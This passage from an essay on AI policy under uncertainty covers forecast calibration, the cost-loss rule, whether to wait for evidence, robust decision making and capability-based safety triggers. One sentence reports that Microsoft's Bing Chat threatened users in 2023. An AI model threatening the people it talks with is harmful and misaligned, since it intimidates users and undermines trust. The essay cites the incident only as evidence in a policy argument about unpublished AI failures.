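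Climate centres sometimes apply a similar standard to their own forecasts. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* says that its seasonal rain forecast for Europe, started in July and looking four to six months ahead, is "not reliable at all" and shouldn't be used except in unusual circumstances. For the tropics, it reports only that the same forecasts tend to be overconfident, which users can adjust for. An AI forecaster could publish similar advice for each subject and lead time.

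### Is it reasonable to wait for better evidence?

Mason uses an invented example to show that uncalibrated forecasts can cost money even when they contain information. An investor starts with $100 and each year divides all the money among three rainfall categories in proportion to the forecast probabilities. The category that occurs pays three times the stake. After ten years the investor has $53.57, although the forecasts put pairs of years in the right order about 68% of the time. The loss came from one year in which the forecast gave only 15% to the category that occurred. Without that year, the investor would have made about 19%.

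Some critics of AI regulation make a stronger objection. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider estimates of the probability of AGI risk meaningless because no past data exists to calibrate them. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to avoid commitments based on speculative estimates. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence specifically when a policy is "highly committal", which is close to the third column of the table.

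Acting too early does harm. Sarma and colleagues list research that nobody pursues, obstacles to open-source development, and compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups. These harms are easy to overlook because they are diffuse and nobody can count innovations that didn't happen.

Casper and colleagues reply that existing evidence is a biased sample, because companies choose what to disclose and some effects are hard to measure. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. A lack of past harm can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This is a reason to check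 who is asking for more evidence, though it doesn't prove that they are wrong about AI.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeats the description of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting may leave society unprepared. The dilemma is real, but waiting isn't neutral. By the cost–loss rule, someone who won't pay 1 to prevent a loss of 100 is acting as if its probability were below 1%, unless they can spend the money better elsewhere or expect useful evidence to arrive in time.

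Whether that last exception justifies waiting depends on the chance, r, that the loss happens before the evidence arrives. Suppose a loss of 100 has a 30% chance of happening, protection costs 20, and conclusive evidence will arrive later. Acting now costs 20. Waiting costs, on average, 100r for a loss that comes before the evidence, plus 20 × (0.3 − r) for protection bought once the evidence shows that the loss is coming. Waiting is therefore better if r is below 17.5%, and acting now is better if r is above it. For example, waiting costs 10 if r is 5% and 22 if r is 20%.

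A decision to wait therefore depends on a forecast of how much warning there will be. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms but defers dealing with some other risks, partly because it expects no large jumps in capability as long as inputs such as computing power grow continuously. That expectation may be right, but it needs evidence as much as a forecast of rapid progress does.

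The cost–loss rule doesn't settle whether to act when the possible loss is extreme. If someone considers a catastrophe ten million times as bad as the cost of a precaution, the probability threshold for acting falls to one in ten million. No record could show that a forecaster is calibrated at probabilities that low, and the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution. It makes more sense to compare precautions and choose those that seem to reduce the risk most for the same money, which requires a rough ranking rather than a calibrated probability.

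Casper and colleagues propose that governments begin with rules that help people identify and study AI risks. This fits the evidence standard well, because such rules commit governments to much less than restrictions on AI systems would and produce the evidence needed for later decisions. These rules don't help if the harm comes before the evidence, so the argument about notice applies here too.

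### Acting without calibrated probabilities

One alternative is to look for choices that hold up across several scenarios. Mengesha contrasts this with "predict-then-act" planning, in which people either can't agree on a forecast or commit themselves to one that turns out wrong. Robust decision making instead tests each option against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. The example below uses three futures and invented total costs:

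| Option | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 50 | 200 | 160 |
| Start small and expand if needed | 10 | 25 | 70 | 30 |
| Prepare fully now | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An option's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best option in the same future. Starting small has the lowest maximum regret, 30, and people can work this out without agreeing on the probabilities. For a similar reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend investing in technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, which would be useful to a government whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

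The result depends heavily on the futures and costs that the planner chooses. If starting small would cost 90 under fast progress instead of 70, its largest regret would be 50 and full preparation would become the preferred option. The method also gives an unlikely future the same influence as a likely one. If slow progress had a 90% chance, moderate 8% and fast 2%, no preparation would cost 8 on average and starting small would cost 12.4. When probabilities are left out, the choice of scenarios determines part of what the probabilities would have determined.

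Another approach is to prepare a response in advance and act when a measurement reaches a trigger. *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* (Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues) discusses how to choose the forecast level at which early humanitarian action is better than inaction. Mengesha describes triggers in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies tie stricter safeguards to tests of what a model can do, which avoids having to predict when the capability will arrive.

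But setting a trigger still requires a forecast of how fast AI will progress after it goes off. Suppose a danger begins at a 40-hour time horizon, the response takes eight months, and testing and publication take two. If the time horizon doubles every four months, those ten months contain 2.5 doublings, so the trigger has to be at about 7 hours (40 / 2^2.5). If the doubling time falls to three months, the trigger has to be at about 4 hours, and one set at 7 hours would go off too late.

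Mengesha also identifies several practical weaknesses. False alarms reduce trust and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. Keeping measurements up to date is expensive, and without steady funding it is reduced to occasional reviews. Companies can also weaken their commitments. Anthropic, for example, says it may lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the same capability threshold without that safeguard. As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans, possibly backed by bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act.

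Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic triggers would work for national policy. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single result has dramatically changed policy. They would rather use measurements to prompt a reassessment, which allows for unforeseen circumstances but also makes it easier to do nothing. They would tie economic policies to observed job losses and productivity, but they point out that governments need years to build retraining programmes and extend unemployment insurance, so those preparations have to begin before the trigger is reached.

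Triggers based on past events can also fail when the process changes. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Future fit anticipatory action flagship report* predicts more disasters outside the historical record, although it still describes acting on forecasts as effective. An AI trigger tied to one known danger could likewise miss a new one.

A forecaster can also give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the range is 10% to 40%, someone with a threshold of 5% should act and someone with a threshold of 60% shouldn't, wherever in the range the true probability lies. A range is often enough to make a decision, and only users whose thresholds fall inside it need a better forecast first.

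If the threshold for acting is 20%, a forecast of 10% to 40% doesn't settle whether to act. Acting whenever the upper end exceeds the threshold leads to many unnecessary precautions, and acting only when the lower end exceeds it leads to many losses. Using the midpoint, 25%, would favour action, but it replaces the range with the single probability that the forecaster wasn't willing to give. A range for one event is also very hard to check, because either outcome is compatible with any probability between 10% and 40%. Forecasters can therefore protect their reputations by giving very wide ranges, but a range of 5% to 95% would help almost no one decide whether to act.
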